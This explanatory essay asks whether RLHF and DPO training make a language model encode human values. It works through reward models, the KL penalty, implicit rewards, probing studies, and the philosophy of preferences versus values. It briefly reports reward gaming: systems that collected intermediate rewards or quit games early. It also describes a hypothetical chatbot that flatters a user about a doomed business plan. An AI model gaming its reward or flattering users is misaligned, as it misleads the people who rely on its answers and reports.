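# Does a Trained Policy Encode Human Values? What the Claim Means and Where It Misleads

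## What is a policy, and how are human preferences used to train one?

Companies train AI chatbots partly on human judgements about which of two answers is better, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often say that the resulting chatbot "has learned human values". Press coverage uses similar wording, as in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), which described the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the character it wants its chatbot, Claude, to have.

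That sentence implies that people's judgements reflected their values, that training picked up those values rather than something correlated with them, and that the result now governs what the chatbot writes. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, so testing the sentence means checking each one separately, starting with what the training does.

### Policy, reward and value function

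The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score and adjusts itself to score higher. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and any earlier conversation, and the action is the answer, so its policy gives the probability of each possible answer to each possible prompt.

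A neural network computes these probabilities one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a program samples one, and the network repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A model that has only learned to predict ordinary web text already has a policy in this sense, so having a policy does not show that a model has values.

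A reward is the number that a training process assigns to an output or action and uses to adjust the policy. The rule that assigns it is the reward function. In a board game, the designer can give 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Other tasks are harder to score. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what reward function would suit a household robot or a car on a busy street. They also collect cases in which a plausible reward function went wrong. Some systems gathered intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

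A value function gives the expected sum of future reward from a given situation. Suppose a board-game program earns a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise. A position halfway through the game brings no reward, but if the program wins from there nine times in ten, the position's value is 0.9. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls, but a different confusion matters more here. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in one literature and a moral or ethical principle in another, and that papers on RLHF use both senses without always separating them. When an engineer reports that a network "learned the values", this may mean only that it learned to estimate future reward, which has nothing to do with moral values.

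### One prompt, two answers

RLHF replaces the designer's formula with human judgement. Lambert illustrates why this is useful with an example from February 2025, when he asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem was in neat rhyming couplets, about a fish whose heart holds an ocean. The other was looser and joked about the goldfish's supposed three-second memory. There is no answer key for which poem is better, and no one knows how to write a formula for it, but people can say which one they like.

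The first step is to collect such judgments. A rater reads the prompt and both poems and picks one. The saved record consists of the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. Companies collect large numbers of these records, usually from paid workers, for many kinds of requests.

In the second step engineers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. They need some assumption to connect these numbers to the raters' choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who proposed it in the 1950s. It makes the chance that a rater prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

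P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two poems score the same, the formula predicts an even split. If the couplets score 1 point higher, it predicts that about 73 percent of judgements will favour them, rising to about 88 percent for a gap of 2 and about 95 percent for a gap of 3. To fit the network, the engineers start from the recorded choices and adjust the network until the formula gives those choices as high a probability as possible. If 73 raters in 100 picked the couplets, the best-fitting gap is close to 1. In practice a pair may get only one rating, so the network has to estimate the gap from choices on other prompts.

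The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 4 on its own does not mean that an answer is good. A 73 percent prediction also fits two different crowds equally well, one in which 73 people firmly prefer the couplets and 27 firmly dislike them, and one of undecided people who each lean slightly one way.

The third step trains the policy without further input from the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well. Some of these algorithms also train a value function, which estimates the final score of an unfinished answer.

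Without a constraint, this process would push the policy toward whatever text gets the highest reward, including strange text unlike anything the raters saw. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which training started. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they take answers that the trained policy produces, divide each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The objective is the expected reward minus the penalty, which is the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient that sets the penalty's strength.

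A toy case shows the coefficient's effect. Suppose the reference model writes only the two goldfish poems, each half the time, and the reward model gives the couplets 1 and the other poem 0. With a coefficient of 1, staying at half and half scores 0.5. Always writing the couplets earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a total of 0.31. The best policy writes the couplets about 73 percent of the time and scores 0.62. With a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy writes them more than 99.99 percent of the time. These figures follow from the objective's exact solution. The raters and their choices are the same in both cases, so the engineers' choice of coefficient determines whether a taste shared by three-quarters of the raters becomes a tendency in the policy or nearly a fixed habit.

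### From robots to chatbots

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the method to two groups that independently introduced "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2011. Most people cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues as the starting point of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though it still used the older name. They used human comparisons to train systems on control problems. Researchers then applied the method to text, first asking people to choose among four continuations and later between two summaries. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to general question answering with InstructGPT, a model they described as following the preferences of a specific group of people.

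Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, see the main risk of the method in this move from control to language. Control problems have ground truths and a clear notion of success, while value in language is harder to compute or simply vague, yet the optimisation methods stayed much the same. The paper also quotes a 2018 proposal by Jan Leike and colleagues, who described learning from a reward model as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided there is enough feedback. This is a strength, as Leike and colleagues intended, but it also means that the procedure would fit the choices of cruel or careless raters just as readily. Any claim about human values therefore has to rest on facts about the raters and their choices, not on the algorithm. Lambert and colleagues prefer the name "reward model" because it matches the model's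 use as a target for optimisation "rather than an accurate representation of human values".

### What the laboratories do in 2026

AI developers still use human comparisons. Anthropic uses crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5. Google (2026) lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training its Gemini models, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement learning data. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes reward models trained on millions of human preference judgements.

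Developers can also use comparisons without a separate reward model, though the trained policy still depends on what people picked. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that customers supply prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and tuning makes responses like the preferred ones more likely and responses like the others less likely. Kaufmann and colleagues noted in their survey that researchers almost never used this approach for a long time, until language models revived interest in it.

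Using AI raters is a bigger change, because a language model then compares the responses, following criteria that people have written. Sodhi and colleagues observe that such criteria are easy to read and edit, but that developers check them against only a small set of human preferences. Anthropic explained when it published Claude's constitution that it also has Claude rank possible responses for use in training. An interview passage in the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character* describes an early version in which Claude generates queries relevant to a character trait, answers them and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait, "without any human data". People had still chosen the traits, and Lambert adds in lecture notes that Anthropic's character training relied on researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour.

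Anthropic also uses the constitution in training that involves no ranking. It describes three steps for aligning Claude: training on synthetic documents consistent with the constitution, training on demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied environments. All three made the model misbehave less often in tests that tempted it to, in situations unlike those it trained on. The company's impression is that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. Much of what a user would call Claude's values may therefore come from text that a few people at one company wrote and approved.

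The companies want different things from these texts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines "good values" as genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed list of correct values. OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, ranks instructions to determine which ones a model should follow when they conflict. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that it aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Neither company treats its document as a description of the finished model. Askell and colleagues warn that a given version of Claude could have harmful values, and OpenAI warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

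Finally, a program can supply the reward by checking whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests, without relying on anyone's preferences. Such rewards suit training reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. In AI Engineer's account of how Google trained Gemini to reason, feedback on outcomes shaped how the model used its thinking stage, without developers needing to prescribe each step.

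| Method | What judges an answer | Does it rest on recorded human comparisons? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A network fitted to raters' choices | Yes |
| Direct training on pairs | The recorded choices themselves | Yes, when people made the choices |
| AI rater | A language model applying written criteria | At most in part, where developers check it against human choices |
| Documents and demonstrations based on a constitution | Nothing; the model learns to continue the text | No |
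| Program-checked reward | An answer key or a set of tests | No |

A chatbot released in 2026 may have gone through all five. If so, saying it was "trained on human preferences" is true but incomplete, and evidence about raters explains only part of its behaviour.

### The chain

For the part that does rest on comparisons, the everyday claim depends on this sequence:

values → preferences → choices → reward model → policy → behaviour

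One rater of the goldfish poems might value honesty and distrust sentimentality. These values lead her to prefer the poem with the joke about memory. Near the end of a long shift, though, she skims both poems and chooses the one that rhymes, and the company records only that choice. The reward model combines her click with many thousands of others into a score. Training shifts the policy toward answers that score well, within the limits of the KL penalty. When someone asks the chatbot months later for a few lines to read at a funeral, a request no rater saw, the behaviour is whatever the policy produces.

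## In what sense can a policy encode preferences?

An exact formula gives the policy that RLHF would produce from a given reward function if training worked perfectly. The formula also works in reverse, using a policy and a reference model to find a reward function for which that policy is the best one. This is the most precise sense in which a policy can encode preferences, but it is a very weak one.

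### From reward to policy

Take a single prompt x. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives answer y, p_ref(y|x) for the same probability under the reference model, and r(x,y) for the reward. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − (1/b) KL(p, p_ref)

where E is the average over the policy's own answers and 1/b is the penalty coefficient, so a large b means a weak penalty. Both terms are averages over the policy's answers, so they fit into one:

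E[ r(x,y) − (1/b) log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) ]

Multiplying this by b does not change which policy is best. Writing b r as log exp(b r) then gives

−E[ log( p(y|x) / ( p_ref(y|x) exp(b r(x,y)) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence with a minus sign, except that the quantities in the denominator need not add up to 1 across all answers, so they are not probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), solves this. Call the resulting policy p*:

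p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) exp(b r(x,y)) / Z(x)

The expression to maximise is now log Z(x) − KL(p, p*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is p*. This policy gives each answer its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

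Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent, the reward is 2 for A and 0 for B, and b is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39, A gets a weight of 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 and B keeps its weight of 0.8. After rescaling, the best policy gives A about 65 percent of the time.

A gap of 2 corresponds to about 88 percent of judgements favouring A, but the policy gives A less often than that because the reference model rarely did. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the best policy as the updated belief. Someone who sees only the policy cannot tell how much of it came from the reward and how much from the reference model.

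### From policy back to reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = (1/b) log( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) + c(x)

where c(x) is (1/b) log Z(x). It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it has no effect on comparisons between answers. The other term is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that the policy gives more often than the reference model does and negative for answers that it gives less often. In the example, A's implicit reward is 1.18 and B's is −0.82, which recovers the original gap of 2.

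Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this inversion to train a policy without a separate reward model. Their method, usually called DPO, puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry formula, where c(x) cancels:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1/b) [ log(p(A)/p_ref(A)) − log(p(B)/p_ref(B)) ]))

Engineers can compute everything on the right-hand side from the policy and the reference model, so they can fit the policy directly to the raters' recorded choices, as they would otherwise fit a reward model. In the example, the policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between A and B. If 88 percent of raters chose A, training raises A's probability until the prediction reaches 88 percent, which happens when the policy gives A about 65 percent of the time. RLHF with a perfect reward model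 would end at the same policy.

Each DPO update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the language model could degenerate. They tested the full method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When GPT-4 was used to compare summaries of Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for a standard RLHF method at its best setting.

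The paper shows that the probabilities of two models define a score, and that engineers can fit this score to people's choices. Its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", can sound like a discovery that preferences were already inside the model, which is a broader claim than the result supports.

The derivation that matches DPO to RLHF also assumes that the policy can take on any set of probabilities, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompts and answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes others.

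They give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities and has one adjustable number. Raising that number makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. If almost all the recorded comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO raises the number, because most raters prefer the first answer to the third. The second answer, the best of the three, becomes less likely than before training, and the average reward falls. This happens even with unlimited data that fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. In their analysis, which assumes a strong penalty, ordinary two-stage RLHF cannot lower the average reward in this way.

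### A high implicit reward does not make an answer likely

Since the implicit reward measures a change from the reference model, a policy can rank answers correctly by implicit reward and still usually give the worse one. Suppose the reference model in the earlier example gave A only 5 percent of the time. With the same reward gap of 2, the best policy would give A 28 percent of the time and B 72 percent, even though its implicit reward would still be 2 higher for A.

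In practice, a policy's implicit reward and its probabilities can rank answers differently. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the value used in earlier work, the implicit reward ranked the better answer higher in 72 percent of held-out pairs for one model and 77 percent for the other. The policies gave the better answer the higher probability in only 50 and 46 percent of pairs, no better than chance. Weakening the penalty to 0.005 raised the policies' figures to 70 and 68 percent, but one model then broke down and the other followed instructions less well than it had with a moderate penalty.

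*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model on comparisons between valid and invalid Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. On new test pairs, the implicit reward ranked the valid route higher 99.3 percent of the time, but the model produced no valid routes when asked to generate them itself.

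If training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, its implicit reward rises considerably, but the model will still almost never give that answer. A company could therefore show that its chatbot's implicit reward agrees with people's moral judgements without showing that the chatbot's answers do.

### Every policy encodes some reward

The inversion also works for policies that nobody trained on preferences. Given any reference model, any policy is optimal for some reward, provided that both give every answer some probability. If the reward is (1/b) log(p/p_ref), the reference probabilities cancel in the formula for the best policy, Z(x) equals 1, and the result is the original policy.

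Standard language models meet the condition, because they never give a possible next token a probability of exactly zero. A network with random weights that produces gibberish is optimal for a reward that favours gibberish, and a chatbot trained to insult its users is optimal for a reward that favours insults. The claim that a policy "encodes a reward" is therefore true of every policy that meets the condition, so it does not distinguish a chatbot with good values from one with terrible values or none.

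Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *From r to Q* by treating each token as a separate action. They showed that a language model is always optimal for some reward function, but added that this function "may not be smooth or well-behaved". It may therefore be a long list of unrelated scores, with nothing in it that a person would recognise as a value.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a more ambitious result, in which researchers derive an "endogenous reward" from any model trained to predict the next token, without using preference data. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. If the text comes from the open web, this means assuming that the people who wrote it were already doing close to the best thing. The derived reward reflects good values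 only to the extent that that assumption holds.

An implicit reward can also be computed between two models when neither was trained from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) computed one between Google's Gemma models and Meta's Llama models, which are separate families. The calculation treats Llama as if it had been made by training Gemma further.

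### The same behaviour, opposite preferences

The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. Suppose an outsider can see the answers of the earlier policy, which gives A about 65 percent of the time, but does not know what model it started from. The table shows the reward gap the outsider would calculate under different assumptions about the reference model, with b equal to 1 and using the policy's unrounded probability.

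| Reference model's probability of A | Implied reward gap | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.00 | A |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | A |
| 0.65 | 0 | Neither |
| 0.90 | 1.58 | B |

Each gap is the logarithm of the policy's odds of giving A minus the logarithm of the reference model's odds. The policy behaves the same way in every row, so its log odds are always 0.61. A reference model that gives A 90 percent of the time has log odds of 2.20, so the gap is −1.58, a preference for B. The apparent strength of the preference also depends on b. If b were 10 instead of 1, every gap in the table would be a tenth as large.

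A reference that gives every answer the same probability may seem neutral, and people sometimes use one by default. According to *Reward Auditor* (2025), when the reference model is unavailable, its probability is set to 1 for every answer, so the implicit reward depends only on the policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that the same formula follows from an objective that rewards the policy for varied output instead of penalising it for diverging from a reference model.

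This choice treats everything the model tends to write, including stock phrases, as something it prefers. It also favours short answers, since each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. SimPO, a training method that uses no reference model, corrects for length by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length.

A defender of the implicit reward could reply that the choice of reference is not arbitrary when the training history is known. A developer who ran DPO knows the starting model and the coefficient used. Given these, the implicit reward is fixed except for c(x), and it usefully describes what the training changed.

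The reply is correct, but training can push a model toward one answer while the model still usually gives the other. If the starting model gave answer A 90 percent of the time and the trained model gives it 65 percent of the time, training pushed the model toward B, but users still get A in most cases. The developer and the users could reasonably disagree about which answer the model "prefers".

### Four readings of "encodes human values"

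"This policy encodes human values" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own evidence. The names in the table are not standard terms.

| Reading | What it claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The policy's behaviour agrees with people's ratings on cases like those in training | New human ratings on prompts of the same kind |
| Implicit reward | Someone can compute a reward function for which the policy is optimal | The policy's probabilities, a reference model and a value for b |
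| Information | The network contains usable information about what people value | A method that reads this information from the network's internal activity, with controls to show that it is not picking up something else |
| Guidance | This information guides the policy's choices, in new situations too | Experiments that alter the information and observe whether choices change, along with tests in situations unlike those in training |

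Agreement is the easiest claim to check, and developers have good reason to care about it. But it does not show why the policy gives its answers or whether it will keep agreeing elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues also tested their Reddit-trained summariser on news articles, where GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones only 36 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent on Reddit posts. The human-written news summaries may have been harder to beat, so the gap is not a pure measure of lost ability, but it shows that a good score on familiar material cannot be assumed to hold on new material.

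The implicit reward can be calculated without any evidence about people. It becomes informative about their preferences only when someone fixes the reference model and checks the scores against human choices not used in training. Even then, the scores may depend on wording. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards were less accurate than ordinary reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, although they did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This matters for claims about values because a person who likes an answer for its honesty will usually like an honest paraphrase too.

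Evidence for the information reading usually comes from probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activity. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three models that had not been through preference training. The probes distinguished sentences that raised one of six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness, loyalty and authority, from similar neutral sentences with near-perfect accuracy.

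The six concerns corresponded to different but related directions in the network's activity. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. What they share may be emotional charge rather than morality as such, but the study did not test this. Still, models seem to learn a good deal about human morality from ordinary text, before any rater has compared two answers.

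Having this information is different from acting on it. A fraudster may know exactly what his victims care about and use that knowledge against them. Reblitz-Richardson also tested moral dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. Insofar as the network's representation of a dilemma drew on the two conflicting concerns, it drew on them about equally, so it represented the conflict without settling it. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which studies how models plan stories, points out that a probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it to produce text.

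To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this in 14 models, half of them base models and half trained to follow instructions. The researchers located a direction for each moral concern and added it to the network's activity while the model was answering questions, which shifted the model's moral judgements in predictable ways. This shows that adding the direction is sufficient to change what the model writes, but a model might respond to such an artificial push without relying on the direction in normal use.

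Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it. *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing a value-related direction lowered the correlation between a Qwen model's ratings and human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68, while ratings unrelated to value did not change. The model was therefore using this information in its ratings. It also used moral information where it should not have, since removing the moral direction raised the correlation between its ratings of economic value and the correct answers from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. These results are evidence that networks use information about values, but the experiment only tested ratings, and a model that rates things as people do might not act on those ratings when it carries out a task.

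The first three readings can all be true when the guidance reading is false. Suppose a company's raters prefer courteous answers, and the courteous answers in their data also happen to be the honest ones. A policy that favours only courtesy will agree with the raters on similar prompts. Anyone with a reference model can compute the policy's implicit reward, and its network still contains information about honesty from earlier training on web text. But when a user asks for feedback on a business plan that is certain to fail, the policy praises the plan.

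## Are preferences the same thing as values?

In RLHF, raters pick one answer over another rather than stating what they care about, so the training can pass on their values only to the extent that their preferences reflect them. A preference ranks one option above another, while a value, such as honesty or loyalty, is something a person considers worth caring about and can give as a reason for a preference. A research brief from the IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes the usual assumption that preferences are instances of values, and that aligning a model with people's preferences therefore also aligns it with their values.

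### The preferentist view

The brief draws on Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, who in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) called this approach "preferentist" and broke it down into four theses:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
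3. An AI system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Someone can hold some of these without the others, but most alignment methods assume at least two. RLHF and DPO both rely on the first because they fit a reward function to people's choices, allowing for random error.

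Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge all four. Their objection to the first bears most directly on whether a policy has learned values. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a record of preferences contains the result of that process but not the reasons and values themselves.

### Sen and Hausman on preference

Economists and philosophers were debating whether preferences are the same as values long before anyone trained a chatbot. In standard economic theory, each person has one preference ordering, which represents her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen doubted that one ordering could represent all four, and thought that a person who saw no difference between them would be rather foolish.

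In their introduction to the *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), Peter and Schmid say that Sen's argument depends on distinguishing narrow self-interest from sympathy and commitment. Sen used the example of torture. Someone who acts to stop it because the thought of it makes him ill acts from sympathy, since his own welfare is involved. Someone who feels no worse but acts to stop it because he thinks it is wrong acts from commitment. An observer would see the same action in both cases. Similarly, a rater might pick the answer she enjoyed or the one she thinks a chatbot ought to give, and the company would save the same record.

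The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), agreed with Sen that choices do not define preferences. But he wanted economists to keep a single notion of preference and study the many factors that determine people's preferences. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), he defended defining a preference as a person's judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered. He was answering critics such as Erik Angner, who had argued in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that economics does not need an explicit definition of this kind.

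On Hausman's definition, a preference takes into account everything a person thinks relevant, including her values. This gives the preferentist a good starting argument, but two people can reach the same overall judgement from different values, and the judgement alone does not show which values they used.

### The same choice for opposed reasons

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to reject a job applicant whose work was too weak. Answer A gives the true reason in one curt line. Answer B is a warm letter that blames a made-up hiring freeze. Two raters both pick A. The first dislikes the curtness but minds the lie more. The second doesn't mind the lie and picks A because he thinks weak applicants deserve a cold reply.

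We can mark each answer 1 or 0 for honesty and 1 or 0 for coldness, and treat each rater's score as a weighted sum of the two. We can then add a second pair of answers, where C is a warm letter giving the true reason and D is a curt line blaming the invented freeze.

| Rater | Weight on honesty | Weight on coldness | Score of A minus B | Score of C minus D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
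| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

For the first pair, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that each rater will pick A about 73 percent of the time, so their choices won't distinguish them. For the second pair, it predicts that the first rater will pick C about 95 percent of the time, while the second will pick D about 73 percent of the time.

Choices between A and B reveal only the sum of the two weights, which is 1 for both raters, but choices between C and D depend on the difference between the weights, which the sum doesn't determine. A reward model fitted only to pairs like A and B could therefore learn to favour honesty, coldness or some mixture, and each would fit the data equally well.

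More varied comparisons would help. If the raters also compared C with D, the engineers could work out both weights. But the engineers would need comparisons that separate every quality that might matter later, including qualities nobody thought to vary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that someone who doesn't know why people prefer some options is unlikely to predict their preferences about new options in a way those people would endorse.

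### What a ranking leaves out

Philosophers call "better" a thin concept because it evaluates something without describing it. "Cruel" and "fair" are thick concepts, which do both. Someone who calls a letter cruel condemns it and also describes part of what is wrong with it, such as the writer's indifference to the pain it would cause. A reward model's score is thin, because a low score could mean that a letter was cruel, dull or full of spelling mistakes.

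One response is to treat each thick concept as a feature with its own weight, as in the example above. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but think it oversimplifies the concepts. To judge whether an action was helpful, a person has to work out what someone else was trying to achieve and whether the action brought them closer to it. Even "coldness" in that example was a simplification, since a one-line reply that would hurt an applicant might be friendly between colleagues.

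They suggest modelling a decision in three stages instead. A person first evaluates the options under each concept separately, then weighs the results against each other where possible, and finally decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked.

For the first stage, they suggest using language models, which seem to learn roughly how people use evaluative words by imitating human text. Consistent with this, Reblitz-Richardson found that probes could detect moral concerns in models without preference training.

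### Values that do not share a scale

The law article *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* separates two claims. The first is that people value things in several ways that do not reduce to a single larger value. The second is that no single metric measures all the goods they value. The first does not imply the second, because someone could care about both freedom and comfort and still be willing to trade one for the other at a fixed rate.

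Elizabeth Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics*, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, gives a reason to doubt that such a rate always exists. Anderson argues that goods differ in how people should value them as well as in how much. Respecting a colleague and enjoying a meal are different attitudes, and it is not obvious how many good meals would make up for losing that respect.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. This is called a preferential gap. If the options were exactly tied, a slightly higher salary in the second country would make her prefer it, but with a preferential gap she may still have no preference.

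A single reward number cannot represent a person's inability to compare two options. Either one option scores higher or the two scores are equal, so the inability has to be recorded as a preference the person does not have or as a tie. The Bradley-Terry formula gives an even split for a tie, and a rater who picks arbitrarily because she cannot compare two answers would produce the same split.

Defenders of expected utility reply that gaps make people exploitable. Suppose someone has the second option with the higher salary and has no preference between that and staying. She may accept a swap to staying, and then another to the second option with the lower salary, which is plainly worse than what she started with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having gaps therefore need not be irrational.

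Engineers can represent gaps by giving each option several scores, one per value, and leaving two options unranked when each scores higher on a different value. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, grants that this is a real improvement but says it only postpones the problem. A system that moderates online content must eventually leave a post up or take it down, even if leaving it up is better for free expression and taking it down is better for user safety. It must then use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a human. Spizzirri, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, holds that there is no correct weighting.

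This is a stronger objection to a moderation system than to a chatbot. When someone asks whether to emigrate, a chatbot can explain what she would give up either way and leave the decision to her. A moderation system has to make the decision itself. Human moderators do too, and people do not usually conclude that a moderator has no values because she had to make a hard choice. But the argument does rule out presenting the system's choice as the one that human values required.

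### How alignment researchers use the two words

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how often researchers treat values and preferences as interchangeable. They answered a fixed set of questions about each of 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences in place of values, and 87 percent used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9 percent based values on principles.

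The sample partly explains the results. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, including the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and the one that introduced InstructGPT, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. A literature that grew out of RLHF will naturally contain a lot of preference data and reward maximisation, as they acknowledge for utility. The figures are not an estimate for all alignment research, and they predate the long constitutions and specifications of 2026.

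The annotators also disagreed a good deal. On whether a paper defined value, they agreed 75.1 percent of the time. That sounds respectable, but two people who each answered "no" at random for 79 percent of papers would agree about 67 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22 on this question. Some others came out worse:

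| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the paper treat values as preferences or principles? | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Does it use utility maximisation? | 84.2% | 0.37 |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| Does it treat values as static or dynamic? | 51.0% | 0.13 |
| Does it hold that AI should follow human values? | 56.9% | 0.09 |
| Does it locate values in individuals or groups? | 60.8% | 0.03 |

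Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 percent, but their fifteen figures average about 70 percent. The finding about preferences is better supported than the one about definitions, and the 79 percent figure is best read as "most".

A paper does not always need to define values. The InstructGPT paper, as Smart and colleagues quote it, said that its method matched the preferences of a specific group "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". That more modest claim did not require a definition of values.

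### The case for using preferences

Preferences are practical because people can state them quickly and anyone can test predictions about them against new choices. An engineer who knew only that a rater values honesty and humour would not know which goldfish poem to reward. Reinforcement learning also needs a numerical reward, which a reward model trained on preferences supplies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They think a single score is fine for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. But they object to using such a score for a general assistant that advises people on everything.

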